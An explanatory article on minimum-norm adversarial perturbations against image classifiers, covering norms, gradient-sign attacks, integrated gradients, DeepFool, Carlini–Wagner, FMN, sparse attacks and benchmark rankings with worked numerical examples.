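# Minimal adversarial perturbations generated with integrated gradients

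## Adversarial perturbations, norms and integrated gradients

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong label. In the standard case, the input is a photograph and the changes to its pixel values are too slight to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). One of their figures shows photographs that the image network AlexNet labelled correctly before the change and as ostriches after it.

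Integrated gradients (IG) were developed to explain a network's predictions. The method divides the network's output among its inputs, so that each pixel gets a share of the credit for the label. If these shares identify the pixels that support the correct label, an attacker may also be able to use them to choose which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to change the label with a smaller perturbation than other attacks need. Whether the perturbation is smaller depends on how its size is measured and which attacks it is compared with.

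### Logits, margin and boundary

A neural network classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and assigns it to one of several classes. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities, and the classifier returns the most probable class. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

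The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 5.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.0 for car, its margin is 1.8. The model misclassifies an input when the margin falls below zero, and the inputs where it is exactly zero make up the decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation r is any change that moves an input x across that boundary to x + r. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

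Whether a perturbation fools a classifier depends much more on its direction than on its size, so random noise rarely works. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is as wide as the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. When the researchers instead computed perturbations for a particular network, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

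### Measuring a change

Four norms are in common use, and each turns the list of changes r into one number. L0 is the number of values that change at all. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares. L-infinity is the largest single change. Here are all four for two perturbations of an image with only four pixels:

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
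|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Which of these changes is smaller depends on the norm. The upper one is smaller in L0 and L1, the lower one is smaller in L-infinity, and they are equal in L2. An attack that concentrates its changes on a few pixels will therefore look good in L0 and bad in L-infinity, and a claim to have found smaller perturbations means little without a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity and declined to say which norm is best, since none matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

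Papers also differ in how they count changes. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner count the pixel once if any of the three changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *IWA*, a paper on white-box attacks with integrated gradients, count each value separately, so one repainted pixel can count as 1 change by the first method and 3 by theirs. Papers also use different scales for pixel values. A limit of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues give a root-mean-square change per pixel, which must be multiplied by the square root of n to get the L2 norm. Their average of 0.058 for a small MNIST network, with 784 pixels per image, gives an L2 norm of about 1.6.

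### The two attack problems

A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε (epsilon) on the size of the change and looks for the greatest loss within it:

maximise J(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the true class and J is the loss, the quantity that training drives down. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round. The wrong label becomes the requirement, and the size becomes the thing to minimise:

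minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ y

In both problems x + r must remain a legal input, with every value between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in 2013, for the L2 norm and a chosen target label. They noted that it is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so every practical minimum-norm algorithm approximates the solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the fixed-budget problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They treat it as the inner half of a training problem, in which the attacker picks the worst change within the budget and the trainer picks the weights that keep the resulting loss low.

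The fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems are closely related. If an attacker could solve the fixed-budget problem perfectly at every ε, with the negative of the margin in place of the loss, the smallest ε at which the label flips would solve the minimum-norm problem. This need not hold with cross-entropy, because the change with the greatest loss may not be the one that flips the label. With three classes, for example, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each is still right, with a loss of 1.08, while one that gives the true class 0.45 and another class 0.54 is wrong, with a loss of only 0.80. A more important difference in practice is that a fixed-budget experiment reports a success rate, the share of attacked inputs whose label the attack changes at a given ε, which does not show how much of the budget each input needed.

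Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can read the target network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker cannot. Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, distinguish two black-box methods. The attacker can query the target many times to estimate its gradients, or build the perturbation on another network, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. The second method is called a transfer attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of the field, covers white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

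How much weaker an attack becomes when it is built on a surrogate network depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues tested a network that they had trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and a seven-step white-box attack cut that to 50.0%. The same attack cut accuracy to 64.2% when built on an independently trained copy of the network, and only to 86.0% when built on a copy trained only on clean images. These transfer experiments hold ε fixed and count successes. They bear only indirectly on how small a perturbation can be, because a perturbation that must work on an unseen network usually has to overshoot the surrogate's decision boundary.

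### Gradient-sign attacks

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The gradient ∇J lists the slope of the loss with respect to each input. If the loss were linear near x, it would rise by the sum of each slope times the change in that input. Under an L-infinity limit, each input can move independently by up to ε, so the sum is largest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope's sign, as in the formula. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this to explain why adversarial examples exist. With n inputs and slopes of average size m, the loss rises by ε·m·n. This rise grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε, so in an image with thousands of pixels, many tiny changes add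 up to a large change in the loss.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst change within the budget. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of such a model, trained to tell threes from sevens, from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, FGSM also produced an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network.

Carlini and Wagner thought the linear explanation appeared to be true. Three years later, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption that networks are close to linear. A network of the common piecewise-linear kind is linear inside each of many small regions, and one can count how many regions a line crosses. The paper found that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. FGSM still fools networks, but this finding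 weakens the argument that its step is optimal, because the gradient computed at the input changes along the way.

FGSM also does not produce small perturbations, because it changes every input component with a non-zero gradient by the full ε. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25 and all 784 pixels changed, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 7.0 before clipping to the legal range. Szegedy and colleagues needed only about 1.6. The networks were different and the comparison is rough, but the gap is what one would expect. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations. Producing smaller perturbations than FGSM is therefore weak evidence that an attribution-based attack finds minimal ones.

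The obvious repair is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Others call it I-FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

The clip keeps every value within ε of its original and inside the legal range. Some versions set the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps, so that the attack cannot exceed the budget. Unlike FGSM, I-FGSM recomputes the slope at every step. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on the scale from 0 to 255, which meant 20 steps at ε = 16. They attacked the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, then hardly improved until ε passed 32. The iterative attack did better at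 every budget below 48. Its perturbations were also finer and left the picture recognisable at large ε, where FGSM's noise obscured it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, has nearly the same update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))), from a random x₀ within ε of x

Π denotes projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point within it. PGD adds a random start, so the attack can be run several times and the best result kept. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that PGD needs the clipping because of this random start and the free choice of α. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

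They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no attack that relies on gradients alone will find much greater loss within an L-infinity budget than PGD does, though they acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out a rare, isolated maximum. Integrated gradients are computed from gradients alone, so if the conjecture holds, following attributions should not yield a much stronger white-box attack at a fixed budget. It remains open whether attributions can help an attacker find a smaller perturbation, or one that changes fewer inputs.

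Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the direction of the step. Their momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and at μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. Momentum makes the direction steadier and less dependent on the surrogate's quirks at any single point, which improves transfer. With Inception v3 as surrogate and Inception v4 as target, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both had a success rate of 100% on the surrogate. On the target, MI-FGSM reached 48.8%, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM and 28.2% for one-step FGSM. Averaging gradients over several points helped here, and integrated gradients also average gradients, but over a different set of points.

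### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from a defect of the plain gradient as an explanation. The gradient at x describes how the output responds to a tiny nudge, and the output may have gone flat there. Their example has a single variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so an explanation that relies on it gives x no credit for the output, even though x is the only input and f increases from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2.

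Their remedy is to average the gradient over the whole way to x from a reference input, the baseline b. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + s(x − b))/∂xᵢ ds

where F is the output in question and s runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, along a straight line. In words, it is the input's distance from its baseline value times the average gradient along the path. In the example, with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, the average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1. An attacker at x = 2 who wants f to fall gets nothing from FGSM, because the sign of zero is zero. The attribution is positive, so the attacker learns to lower x, though not that x must drop by more than 1 before anything happens.

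The inputs' attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. At any point on the path, multiplying each input's distance by its slope and summing over the inputs gives the rate at which F changes with s. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating that rate from s = 0 to s = 1 gives the total change in F.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in F between the baseline and the input, but it doesn't determine how that change is divided among the inputs. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to x₁. Another complete method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs with interchangeable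 roles and equal values. They concede that preferring one of these two answers is somewhat subjective.

In practice a sum over m points replaces the integral:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(b + (k/m)(x − b))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to F(x) − F(b), so more points are needed if they don't. In the one-variable example, ten points give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98, while the true value is 1. Each point requires a gradient computation, so one attribution takes as much computation as 20 to 300 steps of I-FGSM.

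The user chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that has a score near zero and carries no signal, which for images usually means a black picture. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could add a tiny adversarial perturbation to a photograph of a microscope that brings its score for "elephant" to zero. If that photograph were the baseline, its peculiarities would contaminate every attribution. A drawback of the black baseline is that black pixels never receive any credit or blame, because the formula gives an attribution of zero to any input equal to its baseline value, whatever its gradient.

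Attackers usually take F to be the true class's logit, and they can use the resulting attributions in two ways. One is to choose which inputs to change. Wang and colleagues pick the inputs to perturb by their integrated gradients, which keeps L0 low, and restrain the total change with an L1 or L2 penalty. They argue that the ordinary gradient is too imprecise a guide and leads to unnecessary changes. The other use is to set the direction of the step, as Huang and Kong do:

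x_adv = x − α · sign(IG(x))

The minus sign is there because the attack aims to lower the true class's logit. On ResNet50, Huang and Kong found that the signs of the attributions match the signs of that logit's gradient on 68% of pixels on average, compared with 50% for random signs. For a single step of equal size, any difference between following the attributions and following the gradient must come from the remaining 32% of pixels.

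## What the smallest perturbation is and how it is searched for

For a given network, input x and norm, the minimum perturbation is the exact solution of the minimum-norm problem. Its size, d*(x), is 0 if the network already misclassifies x. Otherwise, d*(x) is the distance from x to the nearest legal point where the decision boundary can be crossed. The label has not yet flipped on the boundary itself, so an attack has to go slightly further, but the extra distance can be arbitrarily small.

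A successful attack finds one misclassified point, and the distance from x to that point is an upper bound on d*. The minimum may well be smaller, because the attack has tried only a few of the points closer to x. Running ten attacks and keeping the smallest result can tighten the bound, but showing that a perturbation is minimal requires a proof that no smaller change flips the label.

### Proving that a perturbation is minimal

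Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, produced such proofs with Reluplex, a program that checks statements about ReLU networks. They encoded the network as linear equations and ReLU constraints, and required the input to lie within a distance δ of x. Reluplex then either returned an input in that region with the wrong label they had specified, or proved that none existed.

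A binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance. The search range initially runs from zero to the size of a perturbation found by an ordinary attack. If Reluplex finds an adversarial example within the midpoint distance, the upper end moves down, and if it proves there is none, the lower end moves up. Carlini and colleagues stopped when the two ends were less than 0.001 apart.

They applied this to ten MNIST digits and the nine possible wrong labels for each, which makes 90 searches per network and norm. Each search started from the result of Carlini and Wagner's attack, described below. On an ordinary network, 38 of the 90 L-infinity searches finished before the time limit, and in those the attack's perturbation averaged 0.042 and the true minimum 0.038. On a copy of the network that they had trained to resist attack, 81 searches finished, and the attack's perturbation averaged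 0.211 and the true minimum 0.193. Averaged over the individual searches, the minimum was about 12% smaller than the attack's result on both networks.

A good attack came close to the minimum, but it did much worse in some individual cases. In many of these, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best perturbation the attack had found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point where every small move makes the result worse even though a better point exists elsewhere. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much. Taking a small first step towards the true minimum did help, but an attacker does not know where the true minimum is.

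The network in these experiments had only three hidden layers of 24 neurons, yet most of the L-infinity searches on the ordinary version ran out of time. A ReLU is either on or off, and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function that is easy to analyse. But 72 ReLUs have 2⁷² possible combinations of states, or about 5 × 10²¹. Reluplex can rule out many combinations together, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. An L1 search is harder still, because Carlini and colleagues had to add a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to express the absolute values. Only 6 of the 90 L1 searches on the ordinary network finished. At the time, sound verification could handle a few hundred neurons, while a network for ImageNet photographs has millions. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*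 mentions later work that made exact computation more efficient, but also describes Reluplex as slow and unable to scale to large networks.

### The first-order distance to the boundary

Without a proof, an attacker can still estimate how far away the boundary is. Let m be the margin at x and g its gradient. For a small change r,

m(x + r) ≈ m + g·r

where g·r is the sum of each slope times the change in that input. To bring the margin down to zero, g·r has to equal −m. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve:

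|g·r| ≤ ‖g‖_q × ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. Since |g·r| must reach m, the change must have a size of at least

‖r‖_p = m / ‖g‖_q

and there is always a change of exactly this size that does the job. The first-order distance to the boundary is thus the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. For a margin of 2 and a gradient of (3, 4), it works out as follows:

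| Size measured in | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| L-infinity | L1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, −0.286) |
| L1 | L-infinity: 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each of these changes lowers the linear estimate of the margin by 2, but they point in different directions. The L2 change points directly opposite the gradient. The L-infinity change moves both inputs by the same amount, as FGSM does, and the L1 change alters only the input with the steepest slope. So the norm determines whether an attack should follow the gradient's signs, its full direction or only its largest entries.

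The legal range of the inputs can change the smallest perturbation. If x is (0.4, 0.3), the second input cannot fall by 0.5. Lowering it to zero reduces the margin by 1.2, and the first input has to fall by 0.267 to remove the remaining 0.8. The L1 distance rises from 0.5 to 0.567, and two inputs change instead of one.

The formula is exact for a linear model with two classes, provided the perturbed input stays within the legal range. For a neural network it gives only an estimate, which can be too high or too low because the slopes change on the way to the boundary and a different wrong class may be nearer. Where the margin is flat, the gradient is zero and the formula gives an infinite distance, even if the boundary is close.

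### DeepFool

Because the slope changes as the input moves, a search can recompute the gradient after each first-order step. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this in the L2 norm. At each step, it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point. For each wrong class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the true class's logit and that class's logit by the L2 norm of the gap's gradient. It then moves the point to the nearest approximate boundary. It repeats these steps until the label changes.

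With a single input, this is Newton's method for finding where a function reaches zero. For example, suppose the margin is x² − 0.25 and the search starts at x = 1. The margin there is 0.75 and the slope is 2, so the first step is 0.75 / 2 = 0.375 and leads to x = 0.625. The next two steps lead to 0.5125 and 0.5002. The boundary is at x = 0.5, so the first step underestimated the distance to it by a quarter. When the steps approach the boundary without crossing it, as they do here, an implementation has to push the final point slightly further to flip the label.

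DeepFool needs few steps, and Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) note in *SparseFool* that its final point usually lies very close to the boundary. However, that point is not necessarily the boundary point nearest to the original image x. Each step is the shortest one from the current point, not from x, so several steps in different directions can end farther from x than necessary. DeepFool stops at the first change of label and never moves along the boundary to look for a closer point.

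### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner put the size of the change and the condition on the label into one formula. For an untargeted attack in L2, they minimise

‖r‖₂² + c · max(m(x + r), 0)

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is a penalty that is positive while the network classifies the image correctly and zero once the label has flipped. For a targeted attack, the highest of the other logits minus the target's logit replaces the margin. An ordinary optimiser then follows the gradient of the whole expression. Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by optimising a substitute variable w and setting the pixel to (tanh w + 1)/2.

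The constant c sets the weight given to getting a wrong label relative to keeping the perturbation small. In the example with margin 2 and gradient (3, 4), a step of length s against the gradient lowers the margin by 5s, so the attack minimises s² + c · max(2 − 5s, 0). With c = 0.1, the best s is 0.25. The margin is still 0.75 there and the attack fails, because a longer step would add more to s² than it would take off the second term. The best s reaches 0.4, the true distance, at c = 0.16 and stays there for every larger c.

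On a real network, a large c makes the penalty dominate the gradient, and the optimiser runs well past the boundary or settles at a distant point. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that flips the label. It runs the whole optimisation with one value of c, then raises c if the label did not flip and lowers it if it did. Each further run halves the interval between the highest value that failed and the lowest that succeeded. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation from all the runs.

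The attack is slow because it must repeat this search for every image. The 12% gap that Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured shows how good its results can be, but they measured it only on a very small network, using L1 and L-infinity versions of an attack built for L2.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents FMN, an attack that does not use the constant c. Like PGD, FMN limits the size of the perturbation to ε, but it changes ε at every step. It works for all four norms. Each iteration has two parts.

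First, FMN adjusts ε. As long as it has not found any adversarial example, it sets ε to the current size of the perturbation plus the first-order distance that remains:

ε = ‖r‖_p + m / ‖g‖_q

In the two-input example, the first L2 limit is 0 + 2/5 = 0.4. Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it makes smaller corrections to ε. If the current point is misclassified, FMN reduces ε by a small percentage to test whether a smaller perturbation is enough, and keeps ε no larger than the smallest successful size so far. If the point is classified correctly, FMN increases ε by a small percentage.

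FMN then adjusts the perturbation by taking a step against the gradient of the margin, bringing the result back within ε if it is too large, and clipping the pixels to the legal range. For L0, bringing it back means keeping the ε largest changes and setting the others to zero. The steps and the corrections to ε both shrink over the run, so the point moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts and drifts towards a nearby point where the perturbation is small. FMN returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. A follow-up, *HO-FMN* (2024), tunes the attack's settings and starts with no limit on the perturbation's size, so that the first steps can search more widely.

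FMN generalises DDN ("decoupling direction and norm"), an earlier attack that also adjusts a limit at each step but works only in L2. DDN rescales every perturbation to exactly the length ε, which Pintor and colleagues argue hinders the search in other norms, especially sparse ones. They compared FMN with four other minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and Carlini–Wagner, on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes. FMN found equal or smaller perturbations on average in almost all the tests. It was also usually faster, except in L2, where the best existing attacks were about as good.

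### Changing as few inputs as possible

The L0 norm needs different methods because it has no useful gradient. Changing a pixel by 0.001 counts the same as changing it by 0.9, so shrinking a change doesn't lower the count until the change reaches zero. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Attacks either replace the count with a smoother function or choose the pixels one after another.

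L1 is the usual replacement, because the smallest L1 change tends to concentrate on a few inputs, as in the table above. Modas and colleagues first tried a version of DeepFool that takes L1 steps. On VGG-16, an ImageNet network, it fooled the classifier on almost every image and altered only 0.037% of the pixels on average. But many of the altered pixels had values outside the legal range, and clipping them reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping inside the algorithm's loop did not help either.

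SparseFool, their solution, accounts for the legal range of each input during the search. It first runs ordinary DeepFool to find a point on the boundary, then treats the boundary there as flat. The gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits gives the direction perpendicular to this flat surface. SparseFool picks the input with the largest entry in that direction and changes it by just enough to reach the surface. If the input reaches the end of its range first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves on to the input with the next largest entry. For x = (0.4, 0.3) and the gradient (3, 4), the second input goes down to zero and the first falls by 0.267, as in the earlier calculation.

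Real boundaries curve, so the label may not have changed when the point reaches the flat surface. If it hasn't, SparseFool runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the procedure. A setting λ makes it aim beyond the estimated boundary. Values of λ close to 1 give sparser perturbations but more failures and iterations. Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA, an older attack that chooses pixels by a saliency score. SparseFool's perturbations were 2.9 times sparser on MNIST and 2.4 times sparser on CIFAR-10.

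*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the gradient more often and revises its selection of pixels. In its first stage, it computes the gradient of the margin at the current image, adds the pixel or pixels with the largest gradients to a selected set, and changes all the selected pixels. It repeats this until the label flips. The selection also depends on a second network's map of how visible a change to each pixel would be.

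A pixel that looked useful early on may no longer be necessary by the end, so the second stage removes pixels. GreedyFool restores the selected pixel with the smallest change to its original value, then tests whether the image still fools the network, trying different strengths for the remaining changes. If it does, the pixel keeps its original value; otherwise, GreedyFool marks it as necessary and moves on to the next. With pixels free to take any legal value, GreedyFool needed a median of 27 pixels on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.5 and 13 for SparseFool. When changes were limited to 10 levels out of 255, the ImageNet medians rose to 222.5 for GreedyFool and 615 for SparseFool. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so failures do not distort these comparisons.

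Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, go back to a smooth replacement, but one much closer to the real count than L1 is:

L0(r) ≈ Σᵢ rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack, σ-zero, averages these values over all inputs to get a sparsity term. When the label is still correct, it adds a penalty equal to the margin plus 1. The extra 1 ensures that the penalty always outweighs the sparsity term. The optimiser's steps mostly lower the margin when the label is correct and only reduce the count when it has flipped.

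Gradient steps alone would leave many changes that are tiny but not zero, so after every step σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises a little when the image is misclassified, which removes more changes, and falls when the network classifies it correctly again. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 networks they tested, and report that σ-zero found smaller perturbations than every competing sparse attack.

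### How the attacks rank

The developers of almost every attack report that it beats its predecessors, usually in tests where they chose the networks, settings and computing time. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. They tested five networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set and four on 5,000 ImageNet images. Each attack was limited to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds at any point, since many implementations return only the last one. For fixed-budget attacks, it also searches for the smallest ε at which they succeed, so that they can be compared with minimum-norm attacks.

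The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result of any attack in the benchmark. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any of them found. It then plots the network's accuracy against the perturbation size, once for these best results and once for the attack under test, and measures the area under each curve:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best results reduce accuracy to zero, A is the area for the attack and A* is the area for the best results. Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, the best known perturbations have sizes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an attack finds perturbations of sizes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Then ε₀ is 0.5, A* is the average of the best sizes, 0.333, and A is the average of the attack's sizes, 0.367. The optimality is 0.133/0.167,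 or 80%. An image on which the attack fails counts as needing a perturbation of size ε₀, so an attack cannot improve its score by failing on hard images. The final score is the average over the networks.

These are the leaders, with their scores in percent on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero |
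| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN |
| L-infinity | APGDₜ, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | APGDₜ |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and APGDₜ runs it against several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that, like Carlini–Wagner, balances the size of the perturbation against changing the label, but it adjusts the balance during a single run. Although APGD is a fixed-budget attack, it finds small perturbations surprisingly well when combined with a search over ε. FMN came fifth in L2 with 90.8, close behind the leaders. The L0 ranking covers only six implementations and excludes SparseFool and GreedyFool.

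The better of the DeepFool implementations among the five worst L2 entries scored 40.6, hardly more than the 37.9 of a one-step gradient attack. It flipped 98.6% of the labels, so the low score must come mainly from the size of its perturbations. The L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner scored 62.5, about the same as FGSM, partly because Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes. Most implementations run 10,000 steps several times to find c. The result shows that the attack is a poor choice when computing time is short, which is compatible with the small gap that exact verification found.

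An attack's performance depends on its implementation. APGD scored 90.9 in L1 on CIFAR-10 with its original code, but about 26 in the ART software library. The ART version restarts the attack five times by default, which uses up the allowed passes before it can try smaller budgets. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best, and advise users to check an implementation before relying on it.

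In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead use the same score to combine attacks, on the grounds that no single attack is best for every image. Their pool holds seven minimum-norm attacks: σ-zero, FMN, DDN, PDPGD, two others and a minimum-norm version of APGD that they wrote. None uses integrated gradients. An algorithm repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the combined score most per pass. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

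For L0, the resulting combination gives most of its passes to σ-zero, in line with AttackBench. For L2, it leaves out DDN, the leader in AttackBench, because an attack is included only if it finds smaller perturbations than the rest of the combination. With 12,000 passes, the combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for testing defences, on all 13 test networks in L1, on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L-infinity. The comparison somewhat favours the combinations, because both are scored against the best known perturbations, which come from the same pool of attacks as the combinations. At AutoAttack's usual L-infinity budget, the combinations matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks.

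Both benchmarks measure the distance to the best perturbation that any member of the pool found, so a score of 99% does not show how far that perturbation is from d*. Nobody has computed d* for networks of this size, but Carlini, Katz and colleagues saw local minima in a tiny network, which is a reason to expect some gap.

### What decides a reported size

The same attack on the same network can give different perturbation sizes, depending largely on what is done after the label first flips. In the example with margin 2 and gradient (3, 4), each sign step of 0.25 lowers the margin by 1.75, so the label flips at the second step, at an L-infinity size of 0.5. With steps of 0.1, it flips at the third step, at a size of 0.3. The minimum is 0.286 in both cases, so if an attack stops at the first change of label, the size it finds depends partly on its step size.

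Bisection removes most of this error. It takes the last point with the right label and the first with the wrong one, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten rounds narrow an interval of 0.25 to about 0.0002. FMN can use a ten-step bisection when it starts from an image of another class. Bisection needs only forward passes, so there is no good reason to omit it and accept a loose result. However, it only shortens a perturbation and does not change its direction. In the example, shortening the perturbation along the sign direction until it reaches the boundary gives an L1 size of 0.571, although 0.5 is possible.

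The equivalent for L0 is to drop coordinates that the attack does not need, as GreedyFool does in its second stage. This can change the ranking of two methods for choosing pixels. If one method selects 40 pixels, 15 of them useless, and another selects 30 useful ones, the first looks worse until both go through the same removal stage, which leaves 25 pixels for the first and 30 for the second. Removal can also increase the other norms, since the remaining pixels may have to change more to keep the wrong label.

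The legal range matters most for sparse attacks, as the fall from almost 100% to 13% showed. An L2 or L-infinity attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so few values leave the range and clipping them has little effect. For all these attacks, the perturbation's size and the resulting label are valid only when measured after clipping.

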